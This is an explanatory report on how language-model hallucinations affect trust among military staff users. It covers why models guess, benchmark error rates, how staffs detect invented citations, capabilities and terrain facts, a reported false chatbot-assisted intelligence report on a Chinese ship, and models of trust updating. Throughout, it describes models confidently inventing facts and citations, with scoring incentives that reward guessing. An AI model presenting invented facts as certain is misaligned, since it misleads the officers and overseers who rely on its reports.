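# Loss of Trust After Language-Model Hallucinations Among Military Users

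## Language models in military staffs and the facts they invent

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to a written request. Soldiers, intelligence analysts and staff officers now use them for much of their paperwork. The models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent, plausible statements that are false or have no source, such as a reference to a manual paragraph that does not exist. A user who notices such an error may trust the model less afterwards, and may stop using it even for work it does well. That reaction may protect the user or deprive them of a useful tool, depending on how often the model errs, on which tasks, and how much harm its errors do.

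### Staff work and the tools in it

A military staff is the group of people who plan, coordinate and keep records for a commander. When a mission arrives, the intelligence section summarizes what it knows about the enemy, the ground and the weather. Planners develop courses of action and compare them. Once the commander has picked one, the staff writes the order that tells each subordinate unit what to do, when, and with what support. Staff members put nearly all of this work into documents, many in a fixed format and most against a deadline. Subordinate staffs then write their own orders from the one they receive, so they can copy a false statement several times before anyone acts on it.

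Doctrine is the official publications that set out how a force operates, including its terms, its methods and which units support which. It lets two units that have never met work from the same order. Officers cite it by publication and paragraph number, much as lawyers cite statutes.

The US Defense Department's main route to language models is GenAI.mil, a secure platform that it opened in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Its first model was Google's Gemini. The department added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Anthropic's Claude is absent because the company and the department disagreed over contract terms on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. ChatGPT Mil supports document-heavy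 work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. It may handle controlled unclassified information, which Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, describes as sensitive but unclassified material that still needs safeguards. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that 1.7 million people had used the platform by September 2026, when a senior official said the department would also put such models on its secret and top-secret networks. That would bring them closer to war plans and intelligence reports.

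Much of the everyday use is for routine paperwork. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, wrote in *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that leaders across the services use language models for evaluations, awards, counseling statements and memos.

Writers at the Army's Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, use AI tools to search hundreds of texts for historical examples, improve grammar and find ideas, according to DefenseScoop's *Army says it’s using AI to help produce doctrine*. One writer gave a tool some first thoughts, got three paragraphs back and kept a single sentence, which he called powerful and useful. The Army acknowledged that the tools invent facts and confuse sources. It described a case in which a tool drew on an outdated manual while writers were preparing a doctrine test. They caught the mistake only because the person writing the test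 was an expert on the topic.

### Why a model invents facts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in an enormous collection of writing. Neither training nor text generation includes a step that checks whether a sentence is true.

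When a fact appears often in the training text, the likely continuation is also the true one. But a paragraph number from a seldom-read field manual may appear there only once or never. Because the training text contains thousands of other doctrine citations, the model still produces a number in the right format, but the number may be wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explain hallucination statistically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They compare generating true statements with the simpler task of classifying statements as true or false. When the training data give a model no way to tell false statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure leads to errors in the text it generates.

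In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) put 350 short questions to several models. Some questions were about real but obscure things, such as works in local galleries or research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others were about paintings and papers that the researchers had made up. The models guessed more often, and declined to answer less often, when the item was real. The researchers suspect that obscure facts appear in the training text often enough to prompt a guess but too rarely to make it correct. If so, a model is more likely to guess when asked about a real but little-read logistics manual than about one that never existed.

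Training can teach a model to output "I don't know" instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model whose best guess has probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing scores better even at one chance in a hundred. If each wrong answer instead loses *c* points, a guess earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with *c* = 9, only when it is more than 90% likely. A staff about to send tanks over a bridge would want a high *c*. Developers who tune models to do well on leaderboards have mostly faced a *c* of zero, and Kalai and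 colleagues would rather change the scoring of the dominant tests than add more special tests for hallucination.

Human ratings also encourage models to guess rather than admit ignorance. After initial training, developers usually adjust a model toward answers that people rate highly, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Yet models do have some usable signal of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that the confidence of larger models matches their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. This makes the scoring explanation more persuasive, because it suggests that better incentives could get models to admit ignorance in a fair share of the cases where they now invent an answer.

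Some researchers go further and argue that nobcan ever eliminate hallucination entirely. Cossio (2025) sets out the proof in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*. For any computable model, a mathematician can deliberately construct a set of "correct answers" that differs from the model's output on at least one question. The proof is valid but of little use to a staff officer, because it gives no rate of hallucination and does not show that anybody would ask the questions a model must get wrong. It also allows only one correct output per question, so an honest "I don't know" counts as a hallucination.

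### Retrieval, and how often current models err

The obvious remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of real documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question, so that it can draw on existing text. The doctrine directorate largely agrees. Its director, Richard Creed, called access to data the basic measure of whether the tools are useful and said that the tools under development can now reach the databases his writers had needed, as DefenseScoop reported from an Army press release.

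Web search greatly reduces hallucinations but still leaves many. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 difficult opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, added two follow-up questions to each conversation, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. A second program then fetched the full text of the cited sources and checked the claims against it. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, hallucinated at an average rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, the rate fell from 54% to 38%. These rates are high because the researchers deliberately chose obscure material, so they are not the error rate to expect in an ordinary memo.

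When a model with search makes an error, it usually cites a real document for something the document does not contain. On the questions about research papers, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's faulty references fell just as sharply, to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still lacked support in the cited source.

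Law is probably the closest of the four fields to doctrine, since both rely on citations to numbered authorities. Among the fields that required citations, search helped least in law. With search, Opus 4.5's error rate fell from 45% to 33%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation.

Newer models do better on at least some measures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from a benchmarking company, put the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and that of Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% in autumn 2026. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, declines 36 and invents 4 therefore has a hallucination rate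 of 10%, although only 4 of its 100 responses are false.

The same measure can also be high for a model that answers most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy on the test, at 68%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46. That implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, or roughly two thirds of the 32 it did not get right. An officer who moves from one leading model to another may therefore get more correct answers and also more invented ones.

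Staff officers more often ask a model to extract information from a long document, and the 2026 results for this task are better still. In Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, a 204-question test updated in August 2026, models had to avoid inventing evidence for a figure that a long document did not contain. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, succeeded every time, GPT-5.5 in 98.1% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 81.4%. Two or three failures in a hundred is a good record, but a planning staff can easily ask a model a hundred such questions in a week.

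### What the errors look like in staff work

Suppose a major wants authority for a command arrangement, and the draft order cites a numbered paragraph of FM 3-0, the Army's manual on operations, but the manual has no such paragraph. This is a fabricated doctrine citation. In a harder case, the paragraph exists but deals with something else. The results of Fan and colleagues suggest that this becomes the usual case once a tool can search. The outdated manual at Fort Leavenworth is a related case. Strictly, it was a retrieval error, since the tool used a real source that no longer applied, but a user who relied on the answer would have been just as wrong.

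A model can also invent a unit capability. Suppose a planner asks for a summary of the available engineer support, and the model writes that a company has a bridging set it does not own. The claim sounds plausible because engineer companies often have such equipment. In Cossio's taxonomy, the same false statement can be either of two kinds of error, depending on what the planner supplied. It is an intrinsic hallucination if the planner supplied the company's equipment list, because the summary contradicts the model's input. If the planner supplied nothing on the subject, the model filled the gap from general patterns, and the error is extrinsic.

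Language models also get terrain facts wrong. A model may wrongly describe a stream as fordable in spring, or place a road on the wrong side of a ridge. Training text contains little local detail of this kind, which makes guessing more likely. Models also misread images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The test measures reliability and contains no military maps, but its results give a reason to expect more errors when a model reads a map image than when it reads a typed paragraph.

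### Trust and reliance

The terms for describing how users respond to such errors come from research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Reliance is a behavior, what people do with the tool's output. In the framework they adopt, beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes what people intend to do, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances allow.

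Trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, in which people follow a tool they should have overruled. In Lee and See's example, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Too little trust can lead to disuse, in which people reject a tool that would have given better results, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific, so a user may trust one function of a system and distrust another. This matters a great deal with a language model, because the same program may polish a paragraph well and get its citation wrong.

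Trust influences how much people rely on a tool but does not determine it. A captain working at two in the morning on an order due at six might have a language model write the draft from her notes, even though she caught it inventing a doctrine paragraph the week before and would tell any interviewer that she does not trust it. She uses it anyway because a late order leaves the companies less time to prepare. This is sensible if she checks every fact before she signs, but it is misuse if she sends the draft unread, however much she trusts the tool. Lee and See also mention the opposite case, in which operators trust the automation and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it.

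Pressure from superiors widens the gap between use and trust. Pentagon leaders have urged staff to use GenAI.mil even for reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Staff may therefore keep using the tool long after they have stopped believing its output, so steady usage after an error is weak evidence that they still trust it. A questionnaire can mislead in the opposite direction, since the captain's answers would suggest that she had stopped using the tool.

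## How an invented fact comes to light

An invented paragraph number doesn't reduce trust in a language model until somebody recognizes it as invented. The captain who caught a false doctrine citation had a reason to trust the tool less, but a colleague who read the same draft and signed it without checking the citation did not. The loss of trust therefore depends on both how many errors the model makes and how many of them people notice.

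Suppose a model drafts an order containing 200 factual claims, 10 of them false. An officer who picks 40 claims at random and checks each one properly can expect to find two false ones, or 5%, which matches the draft's true error rate. If she forgets how few claims she checked and divides the two errors by all 200, she will put the rate at 1%. A colleague who checks none of the claims will find no errors, and after ten such drafts he may honestly report that the tool has never failed him.

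### What makes an error noticeable

A false statement usually comes to light because someone looks it up, a reader already knows the subject, or a later event contradicts it. Looking it up takes a few minutes and an authoritative source. A reader who knows the subject can spot the error immediately and without extra work, but such a reader has to happen to see it, as an expert did at Fort Leavenworth. A later event can expose the error even if nobody checks it or knows the subject, but this tends to happen after people have acted on it.

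The fabricated citation, the invented capability and the wrong terrain fact fare quite differently on these tests.

| Error | Quick check | Who would spot it on reading | Later event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated doctrine citation | Open the manual at the paragraph | A doctrine specialist | Usually none |
| Invented unit capability | Read the equipment list or call the unit | Almost anyone in the unit | The unit objects to the order, or cannot carry it out |
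| Wrong terrain fact | Compare a map or recent imagery, or send a patrol | Someone who has been there lately | Vehicles arrive and cannot pass |

An invented citation is the easiest to expose, because anyone with the manual open can check in about a minute whether the paragraph exists. An invented capability, such as a bridging set the unit does not own, takes more work because equipment lists go out of date, but the order soon reaches people who know what the unit has. Invented terrain details are the hardest to expose. A map shows which side of a ridge a road runs on, but not whether last week's rain has closed a ford, and the people who know may be local farmers or the enemy. This ranking is inferred from how a staff would check each claim, not measured.

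Ranking these errors by harm instead of by how often staff officers catch them would nearly reverse the list, so the errors caught most often may be among the least dangerous. A wrong citation can sit in an order for months without hurting anyone, but a stream wrongly described as fordable will stop a column of vehicles. An officer's opinion of a tool may therefore rest largely on the accuracy of its citations.

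Web search probably makes the remaining errors harder to catch. In tests by Fan and colleagues, most of these errors were claims that the cited source did not support, so a user who checks only that the source exists will miss them.

An invented fact that is easy to check can still go unnoticed if nobody checks it. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, gave 16 people software tasks to complete with help from language-model assistants. The participants often followed wrong advice word for word, including directions to menu options that did not exist, and did not realize it was inaccurate. A menu option is easy to check because the menu is on the same screen, but someone who does not know the software cannot easily tell an invented option from one they have failed to find.

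The study was small, its participants were not soldiers, and models have improved a great deal since, so it gives no rate that applies to a brigade staff. It is still a good reason to treat the number of errors users report as a minimum.

### What a summary leaves out

A reader can test an invented fact because it is on the page, but an omission is harder to detect. Suppose a model condenses 40 intelligence reports into one page and leaves out the report that the enemy has mined a bridge. Every sentence on the page is true, so an officer who looks up each one will find it confirmed and will probably trust the summary more. To find the gap, someone has to read the 40 reports, which is the work that the summary was meant to save. Researchers who study alarms and other detection aids draw a related distinction between false alarms and misses.

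An American missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026 killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying one of the targets as a school and that its systems did not exchange information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on *Los Angeles Times* reporting. The strike shows how much a missing fact can matter, though it is not an established case of a language-model error.

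Critics blamed AI within days of a deadly strike on a school in Iran. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans instead. Whoever was at fault, readers of a target list cannot tell from the list that somebody overlooked a note. Users are therefore likely to underestimate how often a model omits things, and to judge it mainly by what it makes up.

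### Planners who were told to expect errors

People find more errors when they look for them, and one early military trial made that search part of its design. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes a planning exercise at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. A volunteer team from Scale AI, a company that works with the Defense Department, built an experimental model called Hermes for the exercise and loaded it with doctrine, including the adversary's, along with open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. Student teams then used Hermes to plan how to deter an adversary across a whole region without going to war.

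Jensen and Tadross concluded that people still have to try to prove an answer wrong, and that users should watch for hallucinations. Before the exercise, the Scale AI team trained the students in how the model drew on its reference documents and how to question it. During the exercise, the designers recorded the students' questions and talked with them informally about their experience, partly to see whether and when Hermes was hallucinating. An officer working alone with a chatbot usually has no second person watching for its errors.

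Jensen and Tadross judged Hermes outstanding on questions about doctrine, such as how a given country employs diesel submarines, but noted that language models tended to be poor at distances and counting. This pattern can help users decide which answers to check most carefully. However, Jensen and Tadross don't report how many hallucinations occurred, so their account doesn't show whether the students caught most of them or very few. Tadross also managed Scale AI's defense and intelligence accounts, which gave him a commercial interest in a good result. The exercise dates from early 2023, when models were far weaker than they are now.

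In the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments, software that proposed courses of action to military operators also reportedly produced unworkable plans. A bad plan is harder to expose than a bad citation because nobody can disprove it by looking up a page in a manual. Someone who knows the aircraft, the weapons and the weather has to read it through. It may not contain a hallucination, since a plan can fail even if every statement in it is true. But a bad plan does no harm when it is only shown on a screen in an experiment, and the operators were there to judge the plans.

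### The false report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military planned to intercept the ship. The report was false, and a chatbot had helped produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18. The article relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has declined to discuss it.

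Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the US military's special forces, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. That intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

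Some parts of the story are better supported than others. All four of CNN's sources described plans to intercept the ship. The long extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) show that only two of them said armed troops were preparing to board, and that one of those two and another source said military aircraft were in the air. Ynet attributes both the boarding preparations and the aircraft to all four, which overstates the evidence. The two most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from a single source.

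Accounts credit officials with finding the error but differ on who made it. CNN reported that officials "dug deeper into the report" just before the planned operation and found that AI had helped generate it and that the analyst's chatbot had misidentified the material on board. The passage does not identify those officials. The text of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) follows CNN in attributing the misidentification to the chatbot, but the summary line above it attributes the mistake to the analyst.

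CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Straits Times does not explain why the officials looked when they did. Without seeing the chatbot's output, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot made up the nuclear components, misread an ambiguous entry, or combined two true facts into a false claim. The case counts as a hallucination only if CNN's sources are right that the error came from the chatbot and not the underlying intelligence.

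Like an invented capability, the claim about the cargo was a false statement about what somebody possessed. The analyst had the intelligence on the manifest and could in principle have checked the chatbot's conclusion against it. Either the analyst did not do so or the comparison did not reveal the problem. The officers who received the report were less able to catch the error, because they were reading a finished document instead of a chat window and had presumably never seen the cargo.

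The document's appearance probably discouraged them from checking. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, its familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers of such a report expect that an analyst has weighed the sources. So the second use of AI helped to hide the first, even though it may have added no false statements. If nobody had looked again, the boarding party would have discovered the error when it opened the cargo.

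The recipients apparently did not know that they were relying on a chatbot. They trusted an analyst, a command and a type of document. They learned that the claim was false at the same moment they learned that AI was involved, and they could reasonably have blamed any of these. People who see an error cannot always tell which source deserves less trust, and the two versions in The Straits Times are a small example of that confusion.

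### What followed

On the day of CNN's story, a Pentagon official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans, and that it remains committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence and to the responsible adoption of new technology (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). The statement neither confirms nor denies the incident, and it does not specify what rigorous verification requires when a chatbot has written part of a report. According to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organizations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

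Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. In their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they called the ship report a "potential AI-hallucination" and cited reports that a targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike in Minab, Iran. They wanted investigators to find out whether other serious failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

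The senators also argued that professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No current model could meet that standard unaided, so meeting it would depend on the people who check the model's work. If 2% of a model's claims were false and reviewers caught nine in ten of those, one claim in 500 would still be false when distributed. A service that distributes thousands of claims a week would break the rule every week without knowing which claims were wrong.

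No new public rule on checking AI-written intelligence appears to have come out between CNN's story and early December. At that point the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was still working on what a senior training official called "very basic" AI requirements (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*). In October a congressional watchdog had reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target-recognition weapons, so its findings apply only indirectly to analysts who write reports with a chatbot.

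No public evidence seems to show whether analysts at Special Operations Command now use chatbots less, check them more, or carry on as before. CNN's story made the error known far more widely, to everyone in uniform who read or heard about it. Those readers do not know which chatbot failed, so they cannot tell whether it is one they use. A former senior official quoted by Ynet said the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, which does little to help readers identify the chatbot.

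## How much trust one error ought to cost

To judge whether a reaction to an error is excessive, we first have to decide how large a reaction would be reasonable. A user can overreact by lowering her estimate of a tool's reliability further than the evidence warrants, or by giving up the tool on a task where using it, with the necessary checks, would still produce better work. An officer may therefore be right both to consider a model less reliable and to keep using it.

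### Updating an estimate

Suppose a user believes that a model answers 95% of doctrine questions correctly, and then finds an error. She should hardly lower that estimate if she has checked hundreds of the model's answers, but she should lower it a lot if the figure came from a sales briefing.

Statisticians capture this difference by treating a belief about reliability as a tally of past right and wrong answers, some of which may be imaginary. The estimated reliability is the share of right answers, and each new answer the user checks adds one to the right or wrong count. Formally, the belief is a Beta distribution over all possible levels of reliability, written Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* counts right answers and *b* counts wrong ones. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

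Two users can follow the same rule for updating their trust and lose different amounts after the same error, without either overreacting. An experienced user who has seen 19 right answers and one wrong one puts the chance of a right answer at 95%, represented by Beta(19, 1). One more error lowers her estimate to 19/21, or about 90%. A new user may also start at 95%, but with only as much confidence as two answers would give, which is Beta(1.9, 0.1). The same error lowers his estimate to 1.9/3, or about 63%.

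| Starting belief | Before | After one error | After two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1.9, 0.1), a newcomer | 95% | 63% | 48% |
| Beta(19, 1), some experience | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Beta(190, 10), long experience | 95% | 94.5% | 94% |

After one error, every user in the table needs 19 correct answers to get back to 95%, so a slow recovery doesn't mean the user is holding a grudge. Only answers that someone has checked should count.

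Real users depart from this rule in both directions. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted it to the trust ratings of 39 people who looked for threats with the help of four simulated drones. They fitted separate weights for each person's successes and failures with the drones, and failures generally weighed more. In one of their illustrations, a failure counts 50 and a success 20. With those weights, a person's trust in a tool that is right 95% of the time would eventually settle at 88%. Inexperience can explain a steep early drop in trust, but not a gap between trust and reliability that remains after hundreds of checked answers. A person may still have a reason to give failures extra weight, since a trust rating can reflect how much harm a failure does as well as how often failures happen.

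Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found the opposite tendency. They asked 240 people what they would believe about an AI after one right answer and after one wrong one, and inferred from the replies how large a tally of right and wrong answers each person's belief was equivalent to. The participants then saw the AI's real results, with immediate feedback. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required. Such caution makes trust fall less after an error and recover more slowly.

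Raw comparisons can overstate how strongly people react to an AI error. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants sometimes received AI advice that contradicted a view they held firmly, so it looked clearly wrong to them. On the next task, they revised their judgment in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. But most of these cases came from people who seldom revised their judgments anyway. When the analysis controlled for differences between people, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point and could not be distinguished from chance. On another measure, the AI's advice still influenced participants slightly less after such an episode.

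### From belief to use

In an invented example, an officer needs 120 minutes to write an annex, the part of an order that covers one subject, such as engineering or supply. With a model, she spends 30 minutes producing a draft and 40 minutes checking its 20 citations. Four are false, and replacing each takes five minutes, so the total is 90 minutes. She has learned that the model gets one citation in five wrong, but she has still saved 30 minutes.

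The model would have to get ten of the 20 citations wrong before using it took her as long as writing by hand. Even the newcomer whose estimate fell to 63% should expect about seven false citations and a total of 107 minutes, which is still faster. It was reasonable for him to trust the model less, but dropping it for this annex would be an overreaction.

The model is worth using here because its citations are quick to check. Each took two minutes to look up. If each had taken more than three and a half minutes, using the model for the same draft, with the same four errors, would have taken longer than writing it by hand. Terrain facts usually take far longer than that to check. To confirm that vehicles can ford a stream, a unit may have to send a patrol, which takes the same effort whether or not a model has offered an answer. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*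 (2026) similarly teaches students to match their checking to how each tool fails on each task, and to check every generated reference individually.

The example also assumes that she catches every false citation. If she catches nine in ten, an average of 0.4 will get through per annex. If each one later causes somebody an hour of confusion, the average loss is 24 minutes per annex, which is most of the time saved. If a missed error about a ford strands a column under fire, no saving in staff time makes up for it.

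People also skip checks when they are in a hurry. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) describes participants in hackathons (short programming contests) who preferred to review AI-written work in small pieces but accepted larger, less examined pieces under pressure. Penalties can make people check more. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing invented citations, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because the consequences of not checking are worse than the effort of checking.

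*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI unchecked, or give it to the AI, check the result and redo whatever is wrong. The gain or loss from delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated, so the best share is nearly always all or nothing. A slight change in the AI's reliability, or in the worker's skill at checking, can therefore flip the best choice. A user who stops using the AI completely after a small loss of confidence may have crossed the point where the best choice changes, so an abrupt stop on one task does not prove that she overreacted.

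An officer's best choice about whether to rely on a model may not be the best one for the force. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker who overrides an algorithm more accurate than his own judgment because disagreeing with it makes him look skilled. Overriding it is rational for his career but makes his forecasts worse, so judged by the quality of the work, it is disuse, or relying on automation too little.

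The reliability below which a tool stops helping depends on the task and on the kind of error the tool makes. Earlier reviews put it at about 70%. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) studied aids that help soldiers find and identify vehicles, and found that the threshold shifted with the range of the targets, the kind of judgment required, and whether the aid missed vehicles or raised false alarms. These conditions affected trust ratings less than they affected performance, so soldiers may not notice when an aid starts to hurt their performance.

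### Errors that a simple tally misjudges

In 2003 a US Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado jet, ZG710. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts a report's conclusion that the missile's computer routines had enabled the error. If the error followed 10,000 correct identifications, it would barely change the system's average accuracy, but a force that expects another 10,000 should then expect about one more such loss. The force can reasonably keep its estimate of average reliability and still switch off the automatic function until somebody finds the cause. The false report about the Chinese ship calls for similar treatment. It doesn't show much about how often chatbots misread cargo manifests, but it is a strong reason to have a person read the manifest before anyone launches aircraft.

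An error can also be a sign of others that nobody has noticed. If a staff's checks catch nine errors in ten, finding one suggests that the model made about one, but if they catch only one in ten, it suggests about ten. An error found by luck should therefore reduce trust more than one found by a routine check.

Sometimes discovering an error also casts doubt on the earlier tally. Suppose the user with 19 right answers and one wrong one finds a second error, then realizes that she had looked up only four of the 19. If she counts only the answers she checked, she has four right and two wrong, or 67% right instead of 90%. An error can also cast doubt on other answers from the same source. If a tool draws on an outdated manual, as one did at Fort Leavenworth, every answer based on that manual is suspect, though answers from other manuals may be fine.

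Errors that no competent person would make are harder to judge. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), an Air Force officer's study of language models, treats the models as junior lieutenants who are capable but flawed and need constant evaluation. This is good advice about checking, but the comparison misleads when a model invents a doctrine paragraph. A lieutenant who did that would probably be lying, and his commander would have reason to doubt everything else he wrote. A model does it because it generates likely text. The error is therefore a reason to expect more false citations, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model can shorten a paragraph.

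People seem to judge machines by human standards. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. Some saw answers that misread the question in an understandable way, and others saw equally useless answers that no reasonable person would have given. Belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more in the second group, and trust fell 75% more. Only 39% of that group then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the first group. The chatbot was accurate most of the time, so the strangeness of its mistakes was a poor guide to its overall quality.

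Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected a similar result in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* but did not find one. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This may be because participants saw successes along with the failures and received a summary of the results, whereas the parents had seen only mistakes.

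Judging by their bids, participants seem to have underreacted to the number of errors. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate they saw, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. Average bids fell only from 27 cents to 21. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have disliked risk. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for this pattern, in which a large change in what a tool can do produces only a small change in trust.

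For a staff, a ridiculous error also has the advantage of being easy to spot. If an order gives an infantry company a submarine, the first person to read it will notice the mistake.

### Is strong distrust rational in war?

The case for strong distrust starts with the harm errors can do. *Help Wanted*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that uncertainty about mistakes may be acceptable in software that recommends films, but that in war such mistakes can kill one's own troops or civilians. *Why the Military Can’t Trust AI*, from Stanford's research center CISAC, warns that bad decisions by language models could trigger nuclear war. When the possible harm is this great, even a very low error rate can outweigh any time saved.

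A good record in peacetime may also be poor evidence about wartime. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and found that every model's decision quality collapsed when the intelligence was highly contradictory. When much of the information was missing, the models fell back on the most basic figures available and still gave confident recommendations. An enemy will try to create these conditions, so an officer who built her tally on garrison paperwork should give it little weight in combat.

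War also leaves less time for checking. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official says that a force works through its prepared target list in about two weeks, and that commanders then demand new targets quickly. The article finds little evidence that the Pentagon is taking steps to keep users of AI tools sharp. In the annex example, there is no case for using the model without the 40 minutes of checking.

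The main reply is that people also make errors when they work without the tool. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that human operators suffer from bias and stress, vary from one unit to another, and can process far less data than a machine. A tired officer who writes an annex by hand may get two of her 20 citations wrong. In the earlier example, an average of 0.4 wrong citations remained in the draft after checking. Delay can also do harm, and Perry observes that many commanders prefer an 80 percent solution now to a perfect one too late, though he adds that a flawed decision is still flawed when made instantly.

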